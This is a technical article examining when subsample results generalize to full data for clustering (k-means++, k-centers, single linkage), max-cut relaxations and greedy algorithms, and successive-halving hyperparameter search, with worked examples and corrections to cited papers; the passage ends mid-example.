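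A small β keeps the sample small but makes the rule less like k-centers. At β = 1, it is close to picking centres at random. The proved guarantee for softmax k-centers is that, with probability 1 − δ, the largest distance from a point to its centre is at most four times the best possible plus a slack s. This requires

β = (R/s) × ln(k² × u / (l × δ))

where u and l are the shares of points in the largest and smallest clusters of the best solution. For two clusters of equal size and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 4.4. A slack of half of R then requires β = 8.8, which gives a ζ limit of 6,400 and a chain of about 19,000 draws. With a slack of a tenth of R, the limit is about 10¹⁹, which is no help for any dataset.

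In experiments, softmax k-centers did better than this guarantee suggests. Even with a small β, its largest distance from a point to its nearest centre was close to that of Gonzalez's heuristic, or smaller, and on several datasets it matched the ground truth at least as well. Chatziafratis and colleagues explain that always placing the next centre at the farthest point is too pessimistic, and that a smoother rule can do better. Both versions of the paper report good results at β = 1, although their definitions of β agree only when R is 1.

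The theorem compares softmax k-centers on a sample with softmax k-centers on the full data. A team that plans to use Gonzalez's heuristic therefore gets an estimate for a different algorithm, and only experiments connect the two algorithms.

### Experiments on small datasets

The preprint opens with two examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each has 1,000 images in two groups of 500. Chatziafratis and colleagues ran the sampled versions of k-means++ and k-centers on subsamples of many sizes, 1,000 times each. With 5% of the images (50), k-means++ already had the higher average accuracy, and it was also better on the full data. The 5% figure appears in the preprint's abstract but not in the published one.

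The result is an average over 1,000 subsamples, and a team with one subsample of 50 images would see much more noise. If the true accuracy is 80%, 50 labelled images give a margin of error of about 11 points. Scoring both algorithms on the same images cancels some of this error, but a lead of a few points could still easily reverse on another subsample. Averaging over fresh subsamples would reduce the noise but require more labels. After 60 subsamples of 50 images, the specialist would have labelled about 95% of the dataset.

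The published experiments cover four kinds of data and also include single linkage, a third clustering algorithm:

- **MNIST:** handwritten digits, where the true groups are the digits.
- **Gaussian mixture:** points in the plane from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1).
- **Omniglot:** handwritten characters, where the true groups are the languages.
- **Noisy circles:** points scattered around two concentric circles.

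Most of the datasets have 500 or 2,000 points in two equal groups. The Omniglot set has 40 points, and the largest test has 4,000 MNIST images in ten groups. As the subsample grew, the average accuracy of every sampled algorithm over 1,000 trials approached that of the original algorithm on the full data.

Datasets this small don't need subsampling. Picking ten centres from 4,000 points takes about 40,000 distance computations, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second. The experiments support the claim that accuracy on a subsample converges to accuracy on the full dataset, but they don't test it on the massive datasets that motivate the method.

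Whether a small sample works at that scale depends on how ζ changes as the dataset grows. For k-means++, Bachem and colleagues proved that the outlier ratio stays bounded if the data come from a distribution with a limited range. If extreme values become exponentially rarer with distance, as in a bell curve, the ratio grows no faster than (log n)², which quadruples between a thousand points and a million. Under mild conditions, the improvement ratio doesn't depend on n. With heavy-tailed data, such as incomes, the largest values keep growing quickly as records are added, and the outlier ratio can rise with them. A sample size that worked on a pilot of 1,000 records may then be far too small for the full dataset.

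## Single-linkage clustering and the removal of one point

k-means++ and k-centers assign each point to its nearest centre, so both do badly on clusters such as two long parallel rows or one circle inside another. Single linkage can recover such shapes. It starts with every point as its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, until k clusters remain. Astronomers use it to find clusters of galaxies, which often form long strings. It was the third algorithm that Chatziafratis and colleagues studied, and they call it far more brittle than the other two, because a single point can hold two halves of a cluster together.

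### Min-max distance

The *min-max distance* between points x and y is the smallest possible length of the longest hop on a route from x to y that hops between data points. With points at 0, 4 and 9 on a line, the direct hop from 0 to 9 has length 9, but the route through 4 has hops of 4 and 5, so the min-max distance between 0 and 9 is 5.

This distance determines when single linkage puts two points in the same cluster. Once the algorithm has made every merge up to distance d, x and y are together exactly when some route between them has no hop longer than d. Each hop on such a route has already joined its two ends. *Group Invariance and Computational Sufficiency* (2018) states the same rule for similarities and points out that the merges are the steps of Kruskal's algorithm for a spanning tree. With distances, this tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all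 the points. Cutting its k − 1 longest links gives the k single-linkage clusters.

Deleting a point removes every route through it and creates no new ones, so the min-max distance between two remaining points can only stay the same or rise.

How much the min-max distances rise depends on how isolated the deleted points were. If every deleted point has a remaining point within distance r, a route can use those neighbours instead, which lengthens each hop by at most 2r, so no min-max distance rises by more than 2r. More generally, Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli proved that single linkage produces nearly the same tree of merges for two datasets with nearly the same shape, as *Gromov-Hausdorff stability of linkage-based hierarchical clustering methods* (2013) describes. The division into k clusters is less stable than the tree, because a small change can reverse the order of two merges that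 were almost tied.

### Three blocks and a bridge

Suppose three dense blocks of equal size, L, M and R, are at 0, 10 and 16 on a line, with a single bridging point at 5. The gaps are 5 from L to the bridge, 5 from the bridge to M, and 6 from M to R. With k = 2, single linkage makes the two merges at distance 5 and stops, so L and M form one cluster and R the other.

Without the bridge, the gap between L and M is 10. M and R are 6 apart, so they now merge first and L is left as its own cluster. If the ground truth is the clustering with the bridge, all of M is in the wrong cluster and accuracy falls from 100% to about 67%.

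A random sample that contains a fraction s of the points misses the bridge with probability 1 − s:

| Share of points sampled | Chance of missing the bridge | Average accuracy on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 97% |
| 99% | 1% | 99.7% |

The error can also lead an evaluator to choose the wrong algorithm. On these blocks, k-means++ groups M with R unless its two centres fall in M and R, which happens about 13% of the time. Its average accuracy is therefore about 71%, with or without the bridge. Single linkage is 29 points more accurate than k-means++ on the full data, but 4 points less accurate on a sample without the bridge.

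### The stability parameter

Chatziafratis and colleagues define a version of ζ for single linkage, which differs from the one for k-means++. Let w be the largest min-max distance between two points in the same cluster, and b the smallest distance at which two of the k clusters would merge. Both come from the clustering of the full data. Then

ζ = n / ⌈(b − w)/w⌉

where n is the number of points and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

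The rounded number is a lower bound on how many consecutive points must be missing from some route before the clusters can change. A sample produces different clusters only if it joins parts of two full-data clusters before it finishes joining the parts of some other one. Some min-max distance inside a cluster must therefore rise from at most w to at least b. Deleting one point from a route replaces two hops of at most w with one of at most 2w, and deleting t consecutive points leaves a hop of at most (t + 1)w. This hop must be at least b, so t must be at least (b − w)/w. If ζ = n, deleting one point may be enough to change the clusters, whereas if ζ = n/50, at least 50 consecutive points on some route must be missing.

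For the three blocks, w is 5 and b is 6, so (b − w)/w is 0.2, which rounds up to 1, and ζ = n. If R were at 26 instead, b would be 16 and the ratio would be 2.2, which rounds up to 3, so ζ would be n/3. Losing the bridge would then not change how the blocks are clustered, because the gap of 10 between L and M would still be smaller than the gap of 16 between M and R.

The appendix of *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* contains an inequality in the wrong direction. It gives b > w/α when ζ > αn for some α between 0 and 1, which would make a high ζ a sign of well-separated clusters. By the definition of ζ, ζ > αn makes the rounded ratio less than 1/α, so b < (1 + 1/α)w. A high ζ therefore means poor separation, as the surrounding text correctly explains.

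### A sufficient sample size

The theorem for single linkage gives a sample size of order

(k/e² + n/c + ζ) × log(k/δ)

where c is the size of the smallest cluster. The formula leaves out some further logarithms, including one of n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on the sample is then within e of the accuracy on the full data, for any ground truth. The theorem for k-means++ covers only the average accuracy over many runs. A sample of m points takes about m²/2 distance computations, so a tenth of the data costs about a hundredth as much, and the evaluator needs labels for all m points.

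Each term in the first bracket prevents one kind of failure. The term n/c makes the sample unlikely to miss a whole cluster. With m random draws, the chance of missing a cluster of c points is at most exp(−mc/n). If there are two clusters and the smaller has 1% of the points, about 370 draws are enough to keep the chance of missing either one below 5%.

The term ζ prevents wrong merges. A sample misses t particular points with probability at most exp(−mt/n), and when t is the rounded number in the definition of ζ, this equals exp(−m/ζ). The proof adds up this probability over all pairs of points, all positions along the route between them and all combinations of clusters, which gives at most (nk)³ exp(−m/ζ). Keeping this below 5% takes

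m = ζ × (3 ln(nk) + ln 20)

If neither failure occurs, each cluster in the sample consists of the sampled points from one full-data cluster. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, as it does when a specialist labels random points. This gives the k/e² term, which is again about 880 points for two clusters and a 5-percentage-point margin.

For a million points and two clusters, the second requirement comes to 46.5 × ζ. The sample is smaller than the dataset only if ζ is below n/46.5, which means that the distance between the clusters must be more than about 47 times the longest hop inside them. How demanding this is depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose each cluster has about 500,000 evenly spaced points, and the gap between the clusters is a fifth of a cluster's length:

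| Shape of each cluster | Gap, in steps between neighbouring points | ζ | Points needed to prevent wrong merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of 500,000 points | 100,000 | 10 | 465 |
| Square, 707 points per side | 141 | 7,143 | 332,000 |
| Cube, 79 points per side | 16 | 66,667 | 3.1 million |

For the rows, the 880 points from Hoeffding's inequality are enough. For the cubes, the theorem requires more points than the dataset contains.

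The theorem's sample size for squares is far too high, because the proof follows a single route and ignores detours. It is 33 times the 10,000 points in a 1% sample, which is almost always enough to keep the two clusters apart. In more than 99% of random 1% samples, every point in the squares has a sampled point within 35 steps. By the 2r rule, the longest hop inside a square is then at most 71 steps, about half the gap between the squares.

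### Lower bounds

Chatziafratis and colleagues also prove that the cluster-size term and ζ are both necessary. Their proofs use n − 1 draws with replacement, although they describe the results in terms of a sample of n − 1 points out of n, which sounds like deleting one random point. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the dataset. It misses any particular point with probability about 37%, compared with 1/n when one random point is deleted.

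The proof for cluster size uses two tight groups of equal size and one distant point. The ground truth puts both groups in one cluster and the distant point in the other, and single linkage finds these clusters on the full data. On a sample without the distant point, single linkage must separate the two groups, which puts about half of the sampled points in the wrong cluster. According to the lemma, accuracy changes by at least 1/4 with probability 0.27, which is the 0.37 probability of missing the distant point minus an allowance for samples with too few points from one of the groups.

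The paper places the groups at 0 and 3 and the lone point at 6, so ζ equals n, but the lemma is meant to hold for small ζ. Moving the lone point to 1,000 reduces ζ to about n/332 without changing the rest of the argument. A small ζ therefore does not protect against the removal of one point when a cluster contains only that point.

The proof for ζ uses the three blocks and the bridge, where both clusters are large. Accuracy changes by at least 1/12 with probability 0.23. These figures are conservative. For large blocks, accuracy changes by about 33 percentage points with probability about 0.37.

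In some datasets, deleting one random point is enough to change a single-linkage clustering substantially. One example is a row of points 1 unit apart, except that the last gap is 1.5. With k = 2, single linkage cuts off the last point. Deleting almost any other point opens a gap of 2, and the cut moves there. If the ground truth is the original clustering, the points in the smaller new cluster are misclassified, and these are a quarter of all points on average. The paper's caption to this example gives a limit of one half, but that doesn't allow for the best pairing of clusters with ground-truth groups. Deleting almost any point in this row changes the clustering, whereas a random deletion on Chatbot Arena was very unlikely to hit the two votes that decided first place.

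*Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar row to prove that the *average sensitivity* of single linkage can grow in proportion to n. An algorithm's average sensitivity is the expected change in its clusters, counted in points, when one random point is deleted.

### Experiments where sampling worked

On real data, single linkage was much more stable than these examples suggest. Li and colleagues deleted one point, 1%, 5% or 10% of the points from several public datasets, using four clusters and 100 random trials per setting. The clusters from single linkage changed less than those from every other method, including an algorithm they had designed to be stable. They attribute this to the strong cluster structure of real datasets, and prove that single linkage has low average sensitivity when the clusters are well separated.

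The stability of single linkage doesn't show that its clusters were good. The sum of distances from points to their cluster centres was much higher for single linkage than for the other methods. This would happen if it had put nearly all the points in one cluster and a few stray points in the others. Deleting random points rarely changes such a clustering, so it would be stable even if it weren't useful.

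In experiments by Chatziafratis and colleagues on handwriting and synthetic data, single linkage needed larger subsamples than the centre-based algorithms before its average accuracy came close to the full-data value.

In the two-circles example, the outer circle has a radius of 1 and the inner one 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.8. One wide gap in the outer circle does no harm, because its points are still linked the other way round. A sample splits the circle only if it leaves two gaps wider than 0.8. If we ignore the noise in the data, this happens in about 90% of samples of 25 points from the 500, 18% of samples of 50, and fewer than 0.1% of samples of 100.

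The two overlapping bell-shaped clouds are a weaker test. They have no gap between them, so single linkage probably cuts off a stray point and leaves everything else together. Its accuracy would then be about 50% on both the sample and the full data, and the two accuracies would match even though the sample hadn't captured any real clusters.

### Whether zeta can be known in advance

Chatziafratis and colleagues computed ζ for 300 points from two bell-shaped clouds, averaging over 30 datasets for each level of spread. ζ grew as the clouds spread out. It also grew with the noise in points arranged in two circles. They could compute ζ because the datasets were small enough to cluster in full.

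For two clusters, b and w are the longest and second-longest links in the spanning tree of the whole dataset. The straightforward way to find them is to compute the distance between every pair of points, which is about 500 billion distances for a million points. The evaluator then has the full clustering and can estimate its accuracy by labelling 880 random points, without using ζ or a theorem about subsamples. *Sublinear Algorithms for Estimating Single-Linkage Clustering Costs* (2025) notes that producing the full hierarchy of merges takes at least linear time, and estimates the cost of the clustering instead. That cost is a different quantity from ζ, which depends on only two of the links.

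Estimating ζ from the sample is unsafe, because the sample may lack the points that make the clustering fragile. In an example with ten bridge points instead of one, L is at 0, the bridge points are at 1, 2, ..., 10, M is at 11 and R is at 12.5. On the full data, L, the bridge points and M form one cluster and R forms the other, with w = 1, b = 1.5 and ζ = n.

A 1% sample misses all ten stones 90% of the time. The gap between L and M is then 11 and the gap between M and R is 1.5, so single linkage puts L in one cluster and M and R in the other. The value of ζ computed from the sample's m points is m/7, which makes the clustering look much more stable than it is.

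When ζ is unknown, Chatziafratis and colleagues suggest running the algorithms on larger and larger subsets until the results settle. This would fail too. A sample gives the right clusters only if it contains all ten stones, because losing even one opens a gap of at least 2, which is more than 1.5. A sample of half the data contains all ten 0.1% of the time, and a sample of 90% contains them 35% of the time. The accuracy would stay at about 67% as the sample grew, and most samples would give the right clusters only once they contained more than 93% of the points.

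The theorem is therefore most useful when an evaluator knows from the source of the data that its clusters are dense and far apart. Readings from two machines that run at very different temperatures might qualify, if no sensor records the change from one temperature to the other. Even a few readings from that change could link the two clusters.

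## Maximum cut: estimating a graph's value from a random subgraph

Single linkage can depend on one bridging point, so a sample without that point may give a very different answer. The answers to some graph problems depend much less on any single point. A *graph* is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs of them. A *cut* divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. The *maximum cut* problem, or max-cut, asks for the largest cut. It is NP-hard and arises in circuit design and physics.

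A ring of five vertices, 1–2–3–4–5–1, has a maximum cut of 4 of its 5 edges, or 80%. Putting 1 and 3 in one group and 2, 4 and 5 in the other cuts every edge except 4–5. No cut contains all five edges, because a walk around the ring would then switch groups five times and end in the opposite group from where it started.

To sample a graph, an evaluator draws vertices at random and keeps the edges between them. Any four vertices of the five-vertex ring form a path of three edges, and putting neighboring vertices in opposite groups cuts all three. Every sample that leaves out a vertex and has at least one edge therefore has a maximum cut of 100% of its edges, while the full ring's maximum cut is 80%.

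### Dense graphs

Samples give far better estimates on large graphs with many edges. Theorists usually measure cuts in these graphs by *cut density*, the number of cut edges divided by n², where n is the number of vertices. The highest possible density is 0.25, which occurs when every vertex in one half has an edge to every vertex in the other.

Replacing one vertex in a sample of t vertices changes the maximum cut by fewer than t edges, so the density changes by less than 1/t. McDiarmid's inequality then gives the same bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for an average. With 738 vertices, the density is within 0.05 of its average over all samples at least 95% of the time.

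That average must also be close to the full graph's maximum cut density. It is easy to prove that the average can't be much too low. Each edge has the same chance of being in the sample, so the full graph's best cut, restricted to the sample, has the right density on average, and the sample's own best cut is at least as good. The other half of the proof is to show that if most samples have a large cut, so does the whole graph, which *Graph limits and parameter testing* (2006) calls "quite surprising".

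Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, proved that the number of vertices needed depends only on the allowed error, not on the size of the graph. Mathieu and Schudy (2008), in *Yet Another Algorithm for Dense Max Cut*, gave a simple proof that with a constant times 1/e⁴ vertices, the average density of the sample's maximum cut is within order e of the full graph's. For an e of 0.05, 1/e⁴ is 160,000. The evaluator must still find the sample's maximum cut, which is a hard problem at that size.

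### Why sparse graphs need larger samples

An estimate of cut density with an error of 0.05 is useless for a sparse graph. A graph with a million vertices and 10 edges at each vertex has 5 million edges, so its cut density is at most 0.000005. For such graphs, the useful measure is the share of edges cut.

Suppose each of a graph's n vertices has Δ edges. In a random sample of m vertices, each vertex keeps about Δm/n of its edges. If the graph has a million vertices with 1,000 edges each, a sample of 100 vertices has about five edges in total. These edges usually share no vertices, so a cut can contain all of them, whatever the full graph looks like. The sampled vertices average one edge each only when m reaches about n/Δ.

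Even then the sample's cut is too large. A simple *greedy algorithm* shows by how much. It takes the vertices in random order and puts each in the group that cuts more of its edges to vertices already placed. In a random graph, a vertex with k placed neighbours finds them split between the groups roughly as k coin flips would be, and choosing the better group cuts about k/2 + 0.4√k edges. Summed over all vertices, this is a share of about

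1/2 + 0.53/√d

where d is the average degree. With a degree of 10,000, no cut of the full random graph contains more than about 51% of the edges. A sample with an average degree of 100 has a cut of at least 55%. To get the error below e, the sample's average degree must be of order 1/e².

Vertices needed from a graph with a million vertices:

| Degree in the full graph | Average degree of 1 in the sample | Average degree of 100 in the sample |
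|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 (all) |
| 10 | 100,000 | impossible |

Sampling vertices therefore doesn't help on very sparse graphs. Uriel Feige and Gideon Schechtman extended the dense-graph result to graphs in which every vertex has the same degree Δ, provided that Δ is at least of order log n, using a sample of order n log n/Δ vertices. In *Subsampling Semidefinite Programs and Max-Cut on the Sphere*, Barak, Hardt and colleagues (2009) removed the logarithm, reducing the sample to order n/Δ, the smallest size that can work.

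### The Goemans–Williamson relaxation

Since the maximum cut is hard to compute, practitioners often compute an upper limit on it instead. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published the best-known method in 1995. It gives each vertex i a vector vᵢ of length 1, in as many dimensions as necessary, and chooses the vectors to maximise

Σ (1 − vᵢ·vⱼ)/2

over all edges i–j. An edge counts 1 if its two vectors point in opposite directions and 0 if they are the same. If the only allowed vectors were +1 and −1, this would be max-cut itself. Allowing all directions turns it into a *semidefinite program*, which computers can solve efficiently. It is a *relaxation* of max-cut, a problem with looser rules, so its value is never below the maximum cut.

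To get an actual cut, the algorithm divides the space with a random plane through the origin and groups the vertices by which side their vectors fall on. The plane separates two vectors with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. The average cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxation's value.

An evaluator could want to predict the maximum cut, the relaxation's value or the size of the cut that an algorithm finds, which are different quantities. For example, the Petersen graph, with ten vertices and 15 edges, has a maximum cut of 12 and a relaxation value of 12.5, while the Goemans–Williamson algorithm finds cuts that average 11.0 edges.

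Barak and colleagues studied the relaxation's value as a share of all edges. Call the difference between this share and 1 the loss. They proved that if every vertex of the full graph has degree Δ, a random sample of n/Δ vertices, times a factor that grows as a power of 1/e, very probably satisfies

L/3 − e ≤ L′ ≤ L + e

where L is the loss on the full graph and L′ the loss on the sample. If the full graph's value is 0.70, its loss is 0.30, and the sample's value is between 0.70 and 0.90, give or take e. An evaluator who sees 0.90 on the sample therefore knows only that the true value is between about 0.70 and 0.90. This is enough to tell a graph that is nearly all cuttable from one that is far from it, but not to compare two similar graphs.

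The guarantee also holds for tighter relaxations, such as one that adds *triangle inequalities*, which require every three vertices to be consistent with some mixture of real cuts. Barak and colleagues suspected that the factor of 3 is unavoidable in their general theorem, but did not prove it. The factor disappeared when they sampled edges instead of vertices, but this leaves as many vectors to compute as for the full graph.

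### The proof through a denser graph

The upper limit on L′ is easier to prove, since the full graph's best vectors also work on the sample. The lower limit is harder because a sample of order n/Δ vertices has few edges per vertex, and random variation in those edges could make the sample much easier to cut. Barak and colleagues avoid this problem with a *proxy graph* on the same vertices, which joins the two ends of every three-step walk in the original. If the original has a million vertices of degree 50, a sample of 200,000 has an average degree of 10. The same sample can have an average degree as high as 25,000 in the proxy graph.

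The factor of 3 comes from comparing the two graphs. If a cut contains all three edges of a walk, the walk switches groups three times, so its ends are in opposite groups. Therefore, if the ends are in the same group, at least one edge is uncut. Each step of a random walk is equally likely to use any edge, so the uncut share in the proxy graph is at most three times the uncut share in the original. Barak and colleagues prove the same inequality for vectors, then show that it still holds, up to a small error, when both graphs are restricted to the same random sample.

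To get from the sampled proxy graph back to the full original, they take the best vectors for the sampled proxy graph and give every vertex of the full graph the vector of a random neighbour in the sample. For an edge i–j, let u be the neighbour chosen for i and v the one chosen for j. The path u–i–j–v is a three-step walk, so u and v are joined in the proxy graph. The loss on the full graph is therefore at most about the loss on the sampled proxy graph, which is at most about three times the loss on the sampled original.

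The last step works only if nearly every vertex has enough neighbours in the sample, which again requires more than n/Δ vertices. The proof as written needs many more, because one of its main steps requires a sample of order (n/Δ) × ln²(1/e)/e⁸. With an e of 0.1, and ignoring an unspecified constant factor, this is smaller than the full graph only if the degree is above 500 million. The theorem establishes how the sample must grow with n and Δ, but it can't be used to choose how many vertices to draw.

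### Linear programs

Max-cut also has relaxations that are *linear programs*, which usually take less computation to solve. They assign each pair of vertices a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the pair is separated, and maximise the sum over the edges. For any three vertices, the three numbers must sum to at most 2, because no cut separates all three pairs. A triangle therefore has a value of at most 2/3.

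Barak and colleagues proved that random samples can overestimate the value of this kind of relaxation. They constructed graphs on which its value is at most 0.8, but its average value on random samples of slightly more than n/Δ vertices approaches 1 as the graphs grow. Adding many more constraints to the program on the sample does not help.

The graphs in the proof are random graphs in which each pair of vertices has an edge with the same probability p. With a million vertices and a p of 0.01, every edge is in about 100 triangles, and the limit of 2/3 on each triangle keeps the whole graph's value to about 2/3. In a sample of 1,000 vertices, the average degree is 10 and an edge is in only 0.1 triangles on average, so most edges are in no triangle and the limit does not apply to them.

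Longer odd loops still restrict the program, but more weakly. The value on an odd loop of k edges is at most 1 − 1/k, or 0.8 for the five-vertex ring. Loops of five or seven edges are common in a sample as small as 1,000. As the graphs grow while the average degree of the sample stays low, short loops of every length become rare, and the value approaches 1.

So whether a sample is large enough depends on both the data and the quantity the evaluator computes. On these random graphs, order 1/p vertices are enough to estimate the semidefinite value to within the theorem's limits. For the linear program, the sample must have about 1/p² vertices before an edge is in even one triangle on average. In the example, 1/p is 100 and 1/p² is 10,000.

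*Subsampling mathematical relaxations and average-case complexity* (Barak, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), a later version of the work, shows that samples do preserve the value of the most basic linear program. For max-cut this result is trivial because, without constraints on triangles, the program can set every number to 1. Its value is therefore 100% on every graph and every sample, so it gives no information about the graph.

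### Predicting the cut that an algorithm finds

A team choosing between Goemans–Williamson and greedy needs to know how large a cut each would find. Greedy is only guaranteed to cut half of the edges, but it often matches or beats Goemans–Williamson and runs much faster. *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems* gives size generalization theorems for both.

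The first theorem concerns the relaxation's value, and it needs no assumption about the graph, which may be sparse or have weighted edges. Each vertex enters the sample independently with probability t/n, so the expected sample size is t. Let R be the relaxation's value on the full graph, W the total weight of its edges, and R′ the average of the relaxation's value over all samples. Then

|R′/t² − R/n²| ≤ (n − t)/(n²t) × (R − W/2)

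The error is at most (n/t − 1) × (1 − 1/(2s)) as a fraction of the true value R/n², where s = R/W.

| Share of vertices sampled | s = 0.51 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 150% | 400% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 17% | 44% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 11% |

For a small sample, the bound is useful only if the relaxation's value is barely above half the number of edges. Complete graphs meet this condition, and the bound is very tight for them. A dense graph whose edges all run between two groups does not meet it, since it has s = 1, although the paper suggests that dense graphs do in general.

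The theorem also concerns an average over all possible samples. For a single draw from an unweighted graph, the appendix adds an error of √(ln(2/δ)) × n^1.5/t², where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With a million vertices and a δ of 0.05, reducing this extra error to 0.01 takes a sample of about 438,000 vertices. Barak's theorem covers every graph whose vertices all have the same degree, and it needs far smaller samples when that degree is large. Chatziafratis and colleagues say it covers only random geometric graphs, and present their own theorem as a stronger form of it. The advantage of the 2025 theorem is that it also applies to graphs with uneven degrees or weights, and has no factor of 3.

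Predicting the relaxation's value is not enough to predict the size of the algorithm's cut, since two sets of vectors can give the same value and different cuts. For example, take four vertices with an edge between every pair. Two different sets of vectors both give the optimal relaxation value of 4. In the first, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and a random plane cuts 3.65 of the six edges on average. In the second, two vectors point one way and two the opposite way, and every plane cuts 4 edges. On large complete graphs with n vertices, the difference between the two cuts is about 0.09n edges, which is so small compared with a cut of n²/4 that it hardly affects the density.

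The theorem for the algorithm therefore bounds the density of the Goemans–Williamson cut on the full graph between 0.878 times (R′/t² minus the error bound above) and R′/t². Even with no sampling error, a relaxation density of 0.200 allows any cut density from 0.176 to 0.200. If greedy reaches 0.190, the theorem does not determine which algorithm is better.

Greedy is easier to predict. It takes the vertices in random order, so the first t vertices that it places are a random sample, and the cut it has made by then is the cut it would make on that sample alone. Running greedy on a sample is the same as stopping a full run early. The proof, which builds on Mathieu and Schudy's analysis, shows that cut density changes little between the early stop and the end. If t is at least 1/e², the average density on the sample differs from the average on the full graph by at most order

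e + log(t)/√n

For an e of 0.05, ignoring constants, this takes 400 vertices, while Mathieu and Schudy's rule for the maximum cut takes 160,000. The theorem applies only to unweighted graphs, and because the measure is again density, it is uninformative for sparse graphs.

### Experiments on graphs of 50 to 500 vertices

Chatziafratis and colleagues first tested both algorithms on 50-vertex graphs of four kinds, averaging over 150 trials. As the samples grew, the cut densities approached those of the full graph. On two kinds of graph, small samples already showed which algorithm was better. On the other two, the algorithms did about equally well.

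They then ran both on subsets of 2 to 64 vertices from 100-vertex graphs, with 10 trials each. The table gives the average number of edges cut.

| Graph | Algorithm | 16 vertices | 64 vertices | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random geometric (nearby points joined) | Greedy | 61.8 | 972.7 | 2,381.8 |
| | Goemans–Williamson | 60.0 | 997.3 | 2,376.9 |
| Erdős–Rényi (every pair equally likely to be joined) | Greedy | 8.4 | 104.6 | 323.1 |
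| | Goemans–Williamson | 9.0 | 140.6 | 339.8 |
| Barbell (two complete graphs with a few edges between them) | Greedy | 29.6 | 511.5 | 1,254.7 |
| | Goemans–Williamson | 28.2 | 506.5 | 1,249.5 |
| Barabási–Albert (a few vertices have very many edges) | Greedy | 11.5 | 130.1 | 307.6 |
| | Goemans–Williamson | 12.9 | 141.2 | 328.2 |

The paper reports that the ranking of the two algorithms stopped changing by 8 to 16 vertices in all four cases. Its figures contradict this for the random geometric graph, where greedy led on 16 vertices, Goemans–Williamson on 64 and greedy again on all 100. The final gap there is 0.2%, so choosing the wrong algorithm would make almost no difference. The barbell is an easy case because greedy always splits a complete graph into equal halves, which is the best cut at any size.

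These graphs are too small to test the theorem for greedy. In a 100-vertex graph, the term log(t)/√n is 0.28 at t = 16, which is larger than the maximum possible cut density of 0.25. Removing one vertex also matters more in a small graph. In another of the paper's examples, deleting one of the Petersen graph's ten vertices greatly changed how close Goemans–Williamson's cuts came to the relaxation's value.

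Sampling saves a lot of time. On 500-vertex graphs, Goemans–Williamson took 961 seconds on all the vertices, 370 seconds on 80% of them and 0.6 seconds on 20%. The greedy algorithm took 0.6 seconds on the full graph, so a team might be tempted to run greedy in full and Goemans–Williamson only on a sample.

That comparison would favour Goemans–Williamson, because small samples tend to overstate cut density. On the Erdős–Rényi graph, Goemans–Williamson cut 43.7 edges on 32 vertices, a density of 0.043. Greedy's density on all 100 vertices was 0.032, so Goemans–Williamson would appear 32% better, although its real lead was 5%. Running both algorithms on the same 32 vertices gave it a lead of 7%.

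## Choosing training settings from short or small runs

Stopping a greedy max-cut run early gives the same result as running it on a smaller graph. Teams that train machine-learning models use a similar shortcut. They train with less data, fewer steps or a smaller model than planned for the full run, which takes less computation. They use these reduced runs mainly to choose *settings* (also called hyperparameters), such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights.

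When a team chooses training settings from short runs, it only needs the runs to rank the candidates correctly, as when it picks a clustering algorithm on a subsample. It will train the winning setting in full anyway, so the short runs don't have to predict the final *loss*, a measure of the model's error. They predict it poorly. The loss falls during training, so after a tenth of the run it is usually well above its final value.

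Testing a half-trained model on more examples reduces only the sampling error. The gap between its current loss and its final loss remains.

### Successive halving

Successive halving gives every setting a short run, discards the worse half and trains the rest for longer. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took the method from a related statistical problem and applied it to training settings. Eight settings need three rounds, and each round gets a third of the budget. With a budget of 192 units, where a unit might be 1,000 training steps, the rounds are:

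1. Train all eight settings for 8 units each and keep the four with the lowest loss on held-out data.
2. Train those four for 16 more units, which makes 24 in total, and keep the best two.
3. Train those two for 32 more units, which makes 56 in total, and keep the better one.

Training all eight settings for 56 units would take 448 units, and splitting the 192 units equally would give each setting only 24. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, successive halving typically reached accuracy comparable to that of the baseline methods about ten times faster.

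### When the best setting survives

Number the settings in order of final loss, so that ν₁ is the lowest. Let γ(t) be the furthest that any setting's loss can be from its final value after t units of training or more. The best setting is certain to be ahead of setting i at time t if

γ(t) < (νᵢ − ν₁)/2

This is the 2e rule, with the distance to the final loss replacing sampling error. The best setting only has to be in the better half at each cut. At the first cut among eight settings, it survives if the condition holds for the four settings with the highest final losses, since at most three others can then be ahead of it. Close rivals matter only in later rounds, when the runs are longer.

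Let tᵢ be the time γ takes to fall to half the gap between setting i and the best. Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving finds the best of n settings if the budget is larger than

2⌈log₂ n⌉ × maxᵢ i(1 + tᵢ)

An equal split is certain to succeed with a budget above n × t₂. Suppose there are 64 settings and γ(t) = 2/t. If the second-best setting is 0.01 behind the best and the other 62 are 1.0 behind, a budget of about 9,600 units is enough for successive halving, compared with 25,600 for an equal split. If all 63 are 0.01 behind, the sufficient budget for an equal split is still 25,600, but for successive halving it rises to about 308,000. Successive halving therefore helps when most settings are clearly bad early on.

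It can go wrong when a good setting starts slowly. Suppose setting A has loss 0.20 + 0.8/t after t units and setting B has loss 0.10 + 2/t:

| Units of training | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.300 | 0.350 |
| 12 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 24 | 0.233 | 0.183 |
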